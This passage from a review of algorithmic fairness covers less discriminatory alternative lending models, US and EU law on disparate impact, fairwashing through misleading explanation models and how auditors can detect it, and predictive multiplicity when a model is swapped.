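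For a utility of 0.9 in the example, this gives a gap of 0.2 − 0.1, or 10 points. That corresponds to an error rate of 5%.

The threshold is even higher when the disadvantaged group is small. With 900 people in group 1, 100 in group 2 and the same base rates, accepting 20 more people from group 2 would close the gap. U* rises to about 0.95, so a model that is wrong about only 2% of people could have an equally useful alternative with no gap.

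Laufer and colleagues conclude that the limit applies only to models more accurate than most firms can build. This is a good answer to a firm that calls the trade-off mathematically inevitable. It is much weaker evidence that a usable alternative exists, because the rules in the proof require knowing in advance who will repay and which group each person belongs to. Laufer and colleagues also warn that such alternatives may be unavailable or hard to find.

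### Is the fairest model too hard to find?

A firm could also argue that no computer could be expected to find the fairest model. Laufer and colleagues study this claim by assuming that the firm knows every type of applicant, how common each type is in each group, and each type's chance of repaying, and only has to choose which types to accept. Even with this knowledge, deciding whether some choice has a smaller gap with no loss of utility is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

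The proof turns a classic puzzle, finding numbers in a list of integers that add up to zero, into a lending problem. Each positive integer becomes a type of applicant found only in group 1, and each negative integer a type found only in group 2. The number of people of each type is proportional to the integer's absolute value. If the list contains 3, 5 and −8, accepting those three types selects the same number of people from each group, and because the groups are the same size, the gap is zero. Any method that could always find a rule with zero gap could also solve the puzzle.

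Finding a rule that is nearly the fairest is much easier. Laufer and colleagues describe an approximation whose running time grows at most with the cube of the problem's size and in inverse proportion to the permitted error ε. They omit the proof because the method resembles a standard one for the integer puzzle. Their appendix defines the permitted error as a ratio, which does not work when the smallest possible gap is zero, because the approximation would then have to find a gap of exactly zero, which is the hard problem. A fixed margin, such as half a percentage point, avoids this difficulty.

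The result gives courts a reason to require a significant improvement from an alternative. A firm within half a point of the smallest possible gap would then be safe from a plaintiff whose model narrowed the gap by a fraction of a point. If a plaintiff found a model with a much smaller gap, that would suggest the firm had not searched properly. But the approximation needs the true repayment probabilities, which a real firm has to estimate from a sample, so the firm could still miss a better model.

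### What a simple search found

Laufer and colleagues also tested a search that most firms could afford. They retrained the same kind of model many times, either on a fresh random sample of the training data or with a new random seed. From up to 100 of these models, they chose the one with the smallest gap between men and women on an evaluation dataset, then tested that model on separate data. They repeated this 2,000 times for each setting.

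The table compares the chosen model with the average of the candidates. A negative change in the gap means the chosen model was fairer, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The last column gives the share of repetitions in which the chosen model was also the fairest candidate on the test data.

| Dataset and model | What varied | Change in gap, points | Change in utility, points | Chosen model was fairest |
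|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | training sample | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | training sample | −1.7* | −1.9* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | random seed | −0.6* | +1.3* | 30% |
| Adult, random forest | training sample | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | training sample | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | training sample | −1.4 | −0.6 | 2% |
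| German Credit, random forest | random seed | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
| German Credit, random forest | training sample | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1% |

On the Adult census data, the search reduced the gap for every model and also made random forests more useful. On German Credit, where both the dataset and the starting gap were small, it achieved no significant reduction. There, using the evaluation data to pick the fairest of 100 candidates worked little better than choosing at random, which would succeed about 1% of the time.

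The last column matters legally because, even on Adult, a firm that searched in good faith would often reject a model that later proved fairer than the one it chose. Some legal scholars have suggested holding such rejections against firms, and *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* treats them as possible evidence. Laufer and colleagues advise against holding them against firms. The two positions are compatible if courts consider what the firm's own tests showed when it chose its model.

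### How lenders search in practice

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, mostly because regulators inspected them. In the 2026 interviews by Black and colleagues, every participant from a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. The teams usually rank models by risk. They review the input features for protected attributes and close substitutes, then measure disparities for the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans. If they find a disparity, many look for a less discriminatory model.

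Most of these searches are narrow. They usually remove one input feature, retrain the model and check the gap, then repeat for the next feature. Several participants said this no longer works for complex models, where other features can make up for the missing one. Only a few described broader searches, and one engineer's firm used neural networks designed to remove bias.

Fear of disparate treatment claims is a major reason for the narrow searches. Many lenders do not allow their model builders to see data on race or sex. A separate team runs the fairness tests, and at some firms that team can tell the builders to change a model but cannot tell them what was wrong with it. One firm gives its builders an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can use it, so that they cannot infer the demographic data. FaiRS would break such rules because it uses group membership in every round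 of its search.

The tests also have gaps. Except for mortgages, lenders generally have no record of an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. One engineer said lenders mostly test for race and sex because regulators accept this, although the law protects other groups too. At some firms, a model with a disparity passes if its predicted default rates for each group match past rates. One lawyer's bank often skipped the tests for models with standard credit inputs because it was confident it could justify them as common practice.

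Participants worried much more about government examinations than about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews did not cover smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their firms too favourably. But their accounts suggest that the duty to search came mainly from what federal examiners expected, so a new administration could easily remove it.

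### US law in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability. Its policy, as the CFPB later quoted it, is to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies can change their regulations and decide what to enforce.

Several agencies have since moved to limit disparate impact liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its disparate impact rules and leave the standard to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind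 Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). Repeal would not abolish disparate impact claims in housing, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them.

The law has changed most in lending. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule published in April 2026, the CFPB concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The rule took effect on 21 July. The legal dispute is about how to read the statute. The CFPB points out that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The earlier regulation relied on the Act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and named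 *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides.

The Supreme Court has never decided the question for lending. Lower courts have consistently found that the Act prohibits disparate impact, according to Black and colleagues. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups asked a federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from one of the organisations representing them. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

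For now, the existence of a fairer alternative can still support a claim against a hiring model under Title VII or a mortgage model under the Fair Housing Act. For other loans, a borrower would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's reading may affect lenders more than the limits on lawsuits suggest, because lenders searched for fairer models more in response to regulators' examinations than to lawsuits.

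States have their own anti-discrimination laws, and some state regulators have directly asked firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Laufer and colleagues cite guidance from New Jersey's attorney general and a New York circular to insurers as examples. A national lender may therefore still have reason to search for such alternatives, whatever happens to the federal rule.

### The comparable test in EU and UK law

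EU and UK law have a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Britain's Equality Act 2010 asks whether the practice is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In both systems, the organisation using the practice must justify it. A fairer, equally accurate model is evidence that the existing one is not necessary. Claimants can use it to contest the justification, but they do not have to prove an alternative at a separate step. This is close to the allocation of burdens that *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes for the United States, although neither EU nor UK law expressly requires a firm to search for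 other models before deploying one.

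## How far can an explanation understate a model's unfairness?

An explanation can show less than half of a model's unfairness, and sometimes none of it, while matching most of the model's predictions. The maximum understatement depends on how often the explanation and the model disagree, and on the sizes of the groups. FaiRS can estimate how close a given type of explanation could come to that maximum.

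Many organisations use opaque models, such as neural networks or combinations of hundreds of decision trees, which are too complex for people to follow. To explain one, an organisation can train an explanation model, a simple model such as a short decision tree or a logistic regression that imitates the opaque model's predictions. The usual measure of its quality is fidelity, the share of people for whom the two models make the same prediction.

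Suppose some refused applicants suspect a lender of discrimination and ask how its model works. The lender gives them a decision tree that has 95% fidelity and accepts men and women at nearly the same rate. They may conclude that the lender's model is fair, but its acceptance rates could be less equal than the tree's. Fairwashing, a term from *Fairwashing* (2019), means presenting an explanation that looks fairer than the model it explains. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues point out in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022) that European data protection rules do not define a valid explanation, so a company can choose one that suits it.

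### What fidelity guarantees

Let d be the share of people for whom the explanation e and the opaque model b disagree, so that fidelity is 1 − d. Let d_A and d_B be the same share within groups A and B, and let w_A and w_B be the groups' shares of the population. Then:

d = w_A × d_A + w_B × d_B

Each disagreement changes the prediction for one person. The explanation's selection rate can therefore differ from the model's by at most d_A in group A and d_B in group B. The selection gap is the difference between the two groups' rates, so the errors add up in the worst case:

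|gap(e) − gap(b)| ≤ d_A + d_B ≤ d / (smaller of w_A and w_B)

The last step follows from the first equation, because d is at least the smaller group's share times (d_A + d_B).

With 95% fidelity, d is 5%. If the groups are equal in size, the explanation's gap can differ from the model's by up to 10 percentage points. If one group is 10% of the population, it can differ by up to 50 points. For example, say a model accepts 540 of 900 majority applicants and 10 of 100 minority applicants, a gap of 50 points. An explanation could match the model on everyone except 50 of the refused minority applicants, whom it accepts. It would accept 60% of each group and show no gap, with 95% fidelity.

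An auditor can use the same bound to estimate the model's gap from the explanation's. If an explanation has 95% fidelity and a gap of 2 points between two groups of equal size, the model's gap could be anywhere from −8 to +12 points. If the minority is 10% of the population, the auditor would need a fidelity of at least 99.8% to determine the model's gap to within 2 points.

Fidelity guarantees even less about equal opportunity, which concerns only people with the good outcome. The divisor is now the share of the whole population that is in the smaller group and has that outcome. If half of a 10% minority would repay, that share is 5%, so an explanation with 95% fidelity could misstate the gap in true positive rates by 100 percentage points.

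High fidelity is also easy to achieve when the model rarely predicts "yes". If a lender accepts only 5% of applicants, a rule that refuses everyone has 95% fidelity and shows no gap in selection rates between groups. An auditor should therefore compare an explanation's fidelity with that of the best constant prediction.

### The Rashomon set of explanations

The bound allows for any pattern of disagreement, but a real explanation has a simple form and uses only the recorded features. It may be unable to disagree with the model about exactly the people who would narrow the gap. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured what real explanations can do by changing what the Rashomon set contains:

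Rashomon set of explanations = {e in E : loss of e against b's predictions ≤ v}

E is a class of explanation models, such as logistic regressions, and v is the most disagreement allowed. In the earlier uses of FaiRS, loss measured how far predictions were from what people did. Here it measures how far they are from the opaque model's predictions, so an explanation that corrects the opaque model's mistakes has a higher loss than one that copies them.

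This change also avoids the selective labels problem when the measure is statistical parity, because a lender can run its model on refused applicants too.

Aïvodji and colleagues define manipulability as how much fidelity an explanation can keep when its unfairness is limited. To measure it with FaiRS, they replaced the outcomes in the data with the opaque model's predictions and ran the search described earlier. At several fidelity levels from 70% to 98%, they calculated the smallest and largest selection gap among logistic regressions and compared this range with the opaque model's gap.

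The risk of fairwashing depends on the lower end of the range. Suppose the opaque model has a gap of 20 points. If the lower end at 95% fidelity is 18 points, no logistic regression that imitates the model this well can have a gap much smaller than the model's. If the lower end is 3 points, a company could present an explanation that leaves out most of the gap. The upper end doesn't affect this risk because a company has no reason to present an explanation that looks less fair than its model.

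For a neural network, the range was wider on the Adult census data than on COMPAS, and Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that explanations are more manipulable on Adult. Their other experiments also suggest this. But a wider range doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation can understate unfairness more, because part of the width can come from the upper end. The opaque models also had larger gaps on COMPAS, so there was more unfairness for an explanation to leave out.

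The paper plots disparity against fidelity and gives no single score, so an auditor comparing two models has to choose a fidelity level and read both curves there. The auditor could then report the share of each model's gap that an explanation could leave out at that level. In the example above, where the model's gap is 20 points and the lower end is 3, that share is 85%.

As with other FaiRS results, the lower end depends on the model class and the search can miss models, so a low value is stronger evidence of risk than a high value is of safety. Even a very low value shows only that a company could have misled people, not that it did.

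### Tests on four datasets

Aïvodji and colleagues also limited an explanation's unfairness and measured how much fidelity it kept. They used four datasets and four types of opaque model: neural networks, random forests, AdaBoost and XGBoost. The last two are boosted models, which combine many weak models. The explanations were logistic regressions, decision trees and rule lists (ordered if-then rules). They measured unfairness by statistical parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, and equalised odds, which requires both true and false positive rates to be equal.

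The researchers trained the opaque models on about two-thirds of each dataset. They divided the remaining people equally between a test set and a "suing group", which represents people who demand an explanation. They repeated this with ten random splits.

The table gives the opaque models' selection gaps in the suing group. The last column gives the fidelity of logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the opaque model. This result held for every fairness measure and type of opaque model.

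| Dataset | People | Groups | Opaque models' selection gap | Fidelity with under half the unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | women and men | 16 to 17 points | above 92% |
| Bank Marketing | 41,175 | ages 30–60 and other ages | 9 to 10 points | above 96% |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | African-American and Caucasian | 24 to 28 points | above 81% |
| Default Credit | 29,986 | women and men | 2 to 3 points | above 90% |

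Halving the unfairness removes 12 to 14 points from the selection gap on COMPAS, which could change a reader's view of the model, but only 1 to 1.5 points on Default Credit. Fidelity of 90% is also not especially high on Default Credit, where most people do not default. The Adult and COMPAS results are therefore more important evidence.

The bound allows an explanation to greatly understate a model's unfairness while disagreeing with the model on few people. White defendants make up about 40% of the COMPAS records. Halving the neural network's 28-point gap requires disagreement on at least 0.14 × 0.40, or 5.6% of people, so a fidelity of 94% would be possible in principle. The logistic regressions had lower fidelity mainly because a simple model cannot copy a complex one exactly. Explanations trained without a limit on unfairness had only slightly higher fidelity, so an auditor cannot tell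 from a fidelity in the eighties whether an explanation is misleading.

Testing misleading explanations on people the company did not know about mostly failed to expose them. The explanations achieved similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on the test set and on the group used to train them. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that a second group would reveal only the minority of cases in which fidelity drops considerably. This is because the explanations are simple models, which usually generalise well from one random sample of applicants to another.

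Explanations also often remained plausible when the opaque model changed. To simulate the company updating its system, the researchers trained an explanation for one type of opaque model and compared it with the other three types. On Adult, one explanation had 95% fidelity to a neural network and 93% to 95% fidelity to the other models. This example is weak evidence of fairwashing because the explanation had to keep its gap in false positive rates below 5 points, and the opaque models' own gaps were only about 6 points. In some other cases, the explanations did not transfer to the other models.

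If the old and new models make similar predictions, an explanation that fits the old one must also fit the new one to some extent. If the explanation disagrees with the old model on 5% of people, and the new model disagrees with the old one on 3%, then the explanation can disagree with the new model on at most 8%. An explanation can therefore keep understating unfairness after the company replaces the model it was made for.

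### Comparing fidelity between groups

Reporting fidelity separately for each group is more informative than reporting it overall. If fidelity is 95% in both groups, d_A + d_B is 10 points, so the explanation's gap is wrong by at most 10 points, whatever the sizes of the groups. In the example with 100 minority applicants, overall fidelity was 95%, but it was 100% for the majority and 50% for the minority. Anyone who saw those two figures would have reason to distrust the explanation.

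Shamsabadi and colleagues turned this comparison into the first method for detecting misleading explanation models. For each group, it calculates two rates:

- T is the share of people accepted by the model whom the explanation also accepts.
- F is the share of people refused by the model whom the explanation accepts.

The method then uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much these rates differ between the groups. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the explanation as fairwashed.

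The difficulty is that honest explanations also misstate the gap. If the model's selection rate in a group is s, the explanation's rate is T × s + F × (1 − s). When T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

gap(e) = (T − F) × gap(b)

If T is 90% and F is 5%, an explanation would show a 20-point gap as 17 points, even though the explanation treats both groups alike and nobody intended to mislead. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that such understatement is unavoidable whenever the opaque model is unfair and the explanation is imperfect. The threshold therefore has to allow for some understatement.

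In their experiments, scores rose as explanations understated the gap more. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the explanation's selection gap quadrupled the score. They also tested how far a company that knew about the test could still understate the gap, by extending FaiRS to search for the smallest gap among explanations with high fidelity and a score below the threshold. One AdaBoost model on COMPAS had a selection gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, an explanation could show no gap and still pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points.

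The stricter threshold helped, but it still let an explanation leave out half of the gap. The researchers also tried thresholds as low as 0.01, which narrowed the range further. But a lower threshold also makes the auditor more likely to accuse a company whose explanation is merely imperfect.

The test also requires each person's group and the opaque model's prediction for them. An auditor who has this information can calculate the model's selection gap directly, without inferring it from an explanation. The test is still useful for establishing whether the company's explanation was misleading. The law may treat a company that conceals discrimination differently from one that is open about its model's unfairness.

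### Testing explanations of single decisions

Companies often explain individual decisions instead of the whole model. A feature-importance explanation lists how much each feature contributed to one prediction. It can mislead by giving little weight to race or sex when the model relied on them.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations with a method called AXE. It takes the features the explanation ranks as most important, finds other people in the data with similar values for those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the person whose case is being explained. The predictions usually match if the explanation names the right features. Two older measures instead change feature values artificially and record how the prediction responds. A company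 can defeat these measures by using a model that behaves differently on artificial cases.

Rawal and colleagues compared the methods in ten settings. They used credit and criminal justice data, and their models relied on race or sex for real people. AXE gave the correct explanation a better score than the misleading ones in all ten settings, while one older measure failed in seven and the other in three.

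These tests were fairly easy because each model based its predictions on a single protected feature. In practice, a model may combine race with closely related features such as postcode, and several explanations could then predict its output almost equally well. AXE is also narrower than a fairness audit. A model that doesn't use race can still have a large selection gap, and a correct list of its most important features would not show how large the gap is.

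A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, such as a higher income. There are usually many such changes. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a lender tells a woman to earn €10,000 more and work two more years. The model would also have accepted her if her recorded gender had been male. The lender's explanation is true, but it leaves out the fact that matters most for a claim of discrimination.

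They found that such selective reporting is hard to detect even when an auditor has the company's code and its stated procedure. In one test on the Adult dataset, checking ten people revealed nothing inconsistent with that procedure, while checking 100 revealed eight inconsistencies. Scores for the quality of explanations helped little, because the random numbers used to generate explanations often affected the scores more than the selective reporting did.

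Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the company's choices beforehand. Regulators could set a standard procedure for each field, and companies could declare their settings and random seeds before producing any explanations. An auditor who reproduces an explanation confirms that the stated procedure can generate it, but the company may still have tried other procedures and discarded the results.

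### Asking for the model's own predictions

For an audit of group fairness, the simplest safeguard is to ignore the explanation and measure the opaque model's own predictions. This doesn't require the company to reveal the model's inner workings.

The newest evidence supports this approach. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with different fairness gaps, then trained neural networks to estimate those gaps from 4 to 100 queries. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the classifiers' internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone.

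The predictions must be genuine, however, and the same study shows how hard this is to verify. In a second experiment, a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only yes-or-no predictions, the auditing network did no better than chance at telling these false answers from genuine ones, with an AUC of about 0.50. On average, access to the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, and access to all its internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11, to about 0.7, which is still far from reliable. The false answers were deliberately hard to detect, and the classifiers had only five inputs, so the figures may differ for a real lending model. Goyal and colleagues also note that other audit methods might do better with the same access.

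Genuine predictions can mislead too if the company decides which people the auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines a company that discloses only part of its data, chosen to improve the fairness measure the auditor will calculate. Auditors can reduce this risk by drawing the sample themselves from a complete list of applicants.

A more general safeguard is a second source of decisions that the company does not control. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a company that answers auditors through a special interface while its customers use the real system. They argue that an auditor who sees only the special interface cannot expose false answers that satisfy the fairness threshold, however many queries the auditor makes. They propose comparing those answers with the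 decisions that ordinary users receive.

The two sources rarely match. A recruitment firm's audit interface might record gender, for example, while real applications contain only a name. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, the researchers inferred gender from first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. They simulated a company whose model selected women at 24% of the rate for men, and which changed 32% of its negative answers about women to positive when an auditor asked. They report that this was enough to pass the 80% test if the auditor checked only the audit interface, and that 127 comparisons out of a total budget of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detecting the deception.

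That figure needs checking before an auditor relies on it. Wrongly inferred genders would give an honest company about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the test raises an alarm at around 12. At the stated rate of false answers, the paper's formula predicts about 43 mismatches, which would make detection almost certain. The principle doesn't depend on the exact number. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also show that the auditor must estimate the accuracy of the matching independently, because a company that supplies this estimate can make false answers look like ordinary matching errors.

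In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further and argue that no explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model reasons fairly. They imagine two models that give the same answers to every query the method makes but behave differently on real applicants. This is a serious objection to methods that query artificial cases, which a company can learn to recognise. It has less force when auditors use real applications that the company cannot tell from ordinary ones. It also concerns how a model reasons, and an auditor needs only the decisions to measure the selection gap.

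The survey compares these explanations with models that are interpretable by design, such as scorecards that add up points for each feature. If a lender makes its decisions with a scorecard and publishes it, the explanation is the model, so fidelity is 100% and the bound on the understatement is zero. The auditor still has to confirm that the lender uses the published scorecard, for example by rescoring a sample of real applicants and comparing the results with the decisions they received.

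## What happens to individuals when the model is swapped?

When a lender replaces its model with a fairer one of equal accuracy, some applicants lose a loan and others gain one. In the example of the two lending models with ten errors each, switching from Model 1 to Model 2 removes a selection gap of 20 points. Each changed decision moves the gap by 2 points, so the switch must change at least ten decisions. If exactly ten change, five people in group A who would repay no longer get a loan, and five people in group B who would repay now get one. When models of nearly equal accuracy give the same person conflicting predictions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

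### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed the two main measures of predictive multiplicity in 2020. Both compare a benchmark with the other models in its Rashomon set:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of people whose prediction at least one of those models would change.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that a switch to any single one of them would change.

Suppose three models each decide on five loan applicants, and each makes one error.

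| Applicant | Would repay? | Benchmark | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | refuse | accept | accept |
| Ben | yes | accept | refuse | accept |
| Cara | yes | accept | accept | refuse |
| Dev | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Eli | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Switching to V changes the decisions for Ana and Ben, and switching to W changes those for Ana and Cara. Discrepancy is therefore 2/5, or 40%. Three people would get a different decision from at least one alternative, so ambiguity is 3/5, or 60%.

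Accuracy limits discrepancy, because two models with a 20% error rate can disagree on at most 40% of people. It does not limit ambiguity in the same way. If the set also contained a model that was wrong only about Dev and another that was wrong only about Eli, ambiguity would be 100% and discrepancy would still be 40%. Ambiguity also counts a person the same whether one model in a thousand disagrees with the benchmark or half of them do. The flip probabilities of Dai and colleagues capture that difference.

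Swapping the model can affect some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) applies both measures to risk scores, counting a prediction as changed if the score moves by more than a set amount. For predictions of rearrest, ambiguity was 39% among African Americans, 49% among Caucasians and 98% among Hispanics. Results also varied considerably depending on whether a good model was defined by near-optimal loss, AUC or calibration, so an ambiguity figure is hard to interpret without knowing the performance measure and tolerance used.

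### Changed predictions and changed decisions

If a lender applies a cutoff automatically, a changed prediction changes the decision. Where people make the final decision, the effect may be much smaller. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained two models with the same features on slightly different historical records. The models performed about equally well but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

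On average, applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when admissions officers saw the more favourable score, even if the models disagreed substantially. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. The result may not carry over to officials who rely more on scores. Judges in Virginia, for example, gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite.

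A swap can also affect people who have already had a decision. A refused applicant may spend a year meeting one model's conditions for approval, then find that its replacement has different ones. Ganesh and colleagues warn that a model update can invalidate such efforts.

### Does correcting for group fairness make predictions more arbitrary?

In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023), Long, Hsu and colleagues trained ten versions of the same kind of model, changing only the random seed, and then applied a standard fairness correction to each. They measured how much each person's score varied across the ten versions before and after the correction. They used random forests, gradient boosting and logistic regression on three datasets: Adult, a study of US high-school students, and records from Brazil's college entrance exam. For the Brazilian data, the models predicted whether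 a student's humanities score was high or low. White and Asian students formed one group, and all other students formed the second.

Unfairness here is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. On the Brazilian data, the corrections reduced it from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Two of the three corrections made scores more consistent for about half of the students and much less consistent for the other half. In one student performance task, the corrected models' predictions for 20% of students were comparable to a coin flip, although the uncorrected models had mostly agreed about every student.

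Part of this increase arises because corrected models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so a disagreement between them produces a larger spread than one between moderate scores. To check this, Long and colleagues turned the uncorrected scores into yes-or-no predictions. Many people whose predictions had been the same for every seed still received scores that varied by seed after the correction.

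The amount of variation also depends on the correction method. Models corrected with Leveraging gave the same prediction for 90% of people. The fair classification method that FaiRS adapts was one of those that increased the variation. The experiment did not include FaiRS itself, but a developer who uses it has reason to rerun the search with different seeds and compare the predictions.

A fairness limit can create a choice between equally accurate models where there was previously a single best one. Suppose a model accepts everyone above some cutoff on a single feature. A cutoff of 0 has the lowest error, but its unfairness is 0.15 and the limit is 0.10. Among the permitted cutoffs, two tie for the lowest error, and they are equally unfair. The model with the lower cutoff accepts anyone who falls between the two, and the other model refuses them.

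In the experiment, disagreement increased among the models that training produced. But with a fixed ceiling on loss, a fairness limit can only remove models from the Rashomon set, so it cannot increase the share of people about whom at least two models in the set disagree.

In the worst case, everyone's prediction depends on which model is chosen, even if all the models are perfectly fair. Long and colleagues prove that, for some datasets, 21 models can each have an error rate of at most 5% and exactly equal selection rates across groups, yet no one gets the same prediction from all 21.

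Singh and Castillo found much less disagreement in their 2026 study of the Catalan prison tool. They collected 78 scoring systems that were within 1% of the best one they had found and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups. They compared the systems' predictions for the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two systems picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most of the remaining people had scores close to the cutoff.

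That agreement is far higher than accuracy alone guarantees. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, so disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly across people. For 78 models with an error rate of 35%, about the same as the researchers' ordinary scoring systems, the guaranteed agreement is only about 54%. The real models agreed more because they tended to be wrong about the same people, even though they gave quite different weights to the features.

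The two studies are compatible. Singh and Castillo required that a worse record never lower a person's risk score. They suggest that this rule and the fairness requirement may have narrowed the choice of models, but they did not test that explanation separately. Their search may not have found every fair model, so one outside the 78 systems it returned could still reverse a unanimous prediction. With 91% agreement, switching between two of the systems would typically change about 170 of the 1,881 predictions.

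### Is a decision arbitrary if an equally good model would reverse it?

Suppose Ana learns that the benchmark refused her and that two equally accurate models would have accepted her. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated decision like this does not wrong her. In their view, the most plausible meaning of calling a selection method "arbitrary" is that another available method would serve the decision maker's aims better. By that standard the lender did not act arbitrarily, because no other model in the table makes fewer errors.

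Creel and Hellman argue that even a lender with a poor model would not wrong applicants merely by being inefficient, because it owes them no duty to pursue its own profits well. Ana might reply that she and Ben would both repay, so the lender should treat them alike. Creel and Hellman answer that people are alike only relative to a purpose, which here is finding borrowers who repay. Ana's complaint is then that the model serves this purpose imperfectly, and they have already argued that this does not wrong her.

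They argue that the wrong lies in excluding a person across many decision makers. If one lender refuses Ana, she can try another. If every lender uses the same model, or models trained on the same data, she may not get a loan anywhere. More than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated system to screen job candidates, according to a 2021 report they cite. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and how strong it must be depends on how many opportunities the person loses and how important those opportunities are. An arbitrary model provides none, while an accurate model provides some, though it may not be enough. Group fairness does not solve the problem, because a model can satisfy a group fairness measure and still misjudge the same people everywhere.

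The opposing view is that the lender owes Ana a reason for using this model. The lender can say that her score was below the cutoff and that it uses the score because the model is accurate, but accuracy is an equally good reason to use a model that would accept her. In 2022, Black and colleagues called this problem a "crisis of justifiability". Creel and Hellman reply that a duty to explain decisions has other purposes: helping to expose the use of race or sex, letting applicants correct mistakes in their records, and showing them what they could improve. None of these requires a reason for preferring one good model to another.

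Creel and Hellman's reply is convincing for a lender with many competitors. It is much weaker for a court, since a defendant cannot take the case to another court that uses a different model. They make an exception for criminal justice, where they think people have a claim to accurate decisions. They also accept that an employer who announces its criteria may owe it to applicants to follow those criteria.

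A smaller disparity is a reason to prefer one accurate model to another. If the lender switches to V for this reason, it can tell Ben why it uses the model that refuses him. But when several models are equally fair, fairness gives no reason to choose one over the others. In the experiment by Long and colleagues, fairness could explain why someone used a corrected model, but not why they chose the version from one seed over another.

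Dai and colleagues ask whether changed predictions are harmful if they affect only people whose outcomes are very uncertain, or if every group has the same chance of being affected. Uncertainty makes it harder to call either prediction a mistake, but the person still bears the consequences of the choice of model. Unequal chances would harm groups as well as individuals. There is little legal guidance so far. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines hiring under Canadian anti-discrimination law, found little earlier discussion of the legal implications.

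### Remedies and their cost to fairness

Long and colleagues average the scores of several corrected models. They prove that the chance of two such averages differing by more than a given amount falls exponentially as the number of models grows. In their tests, averages of 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the US high-school data varied no more than the uncorrected random forests. The average of the gaps in true and false positive rates stayed low, at 0.04 to 0.06.

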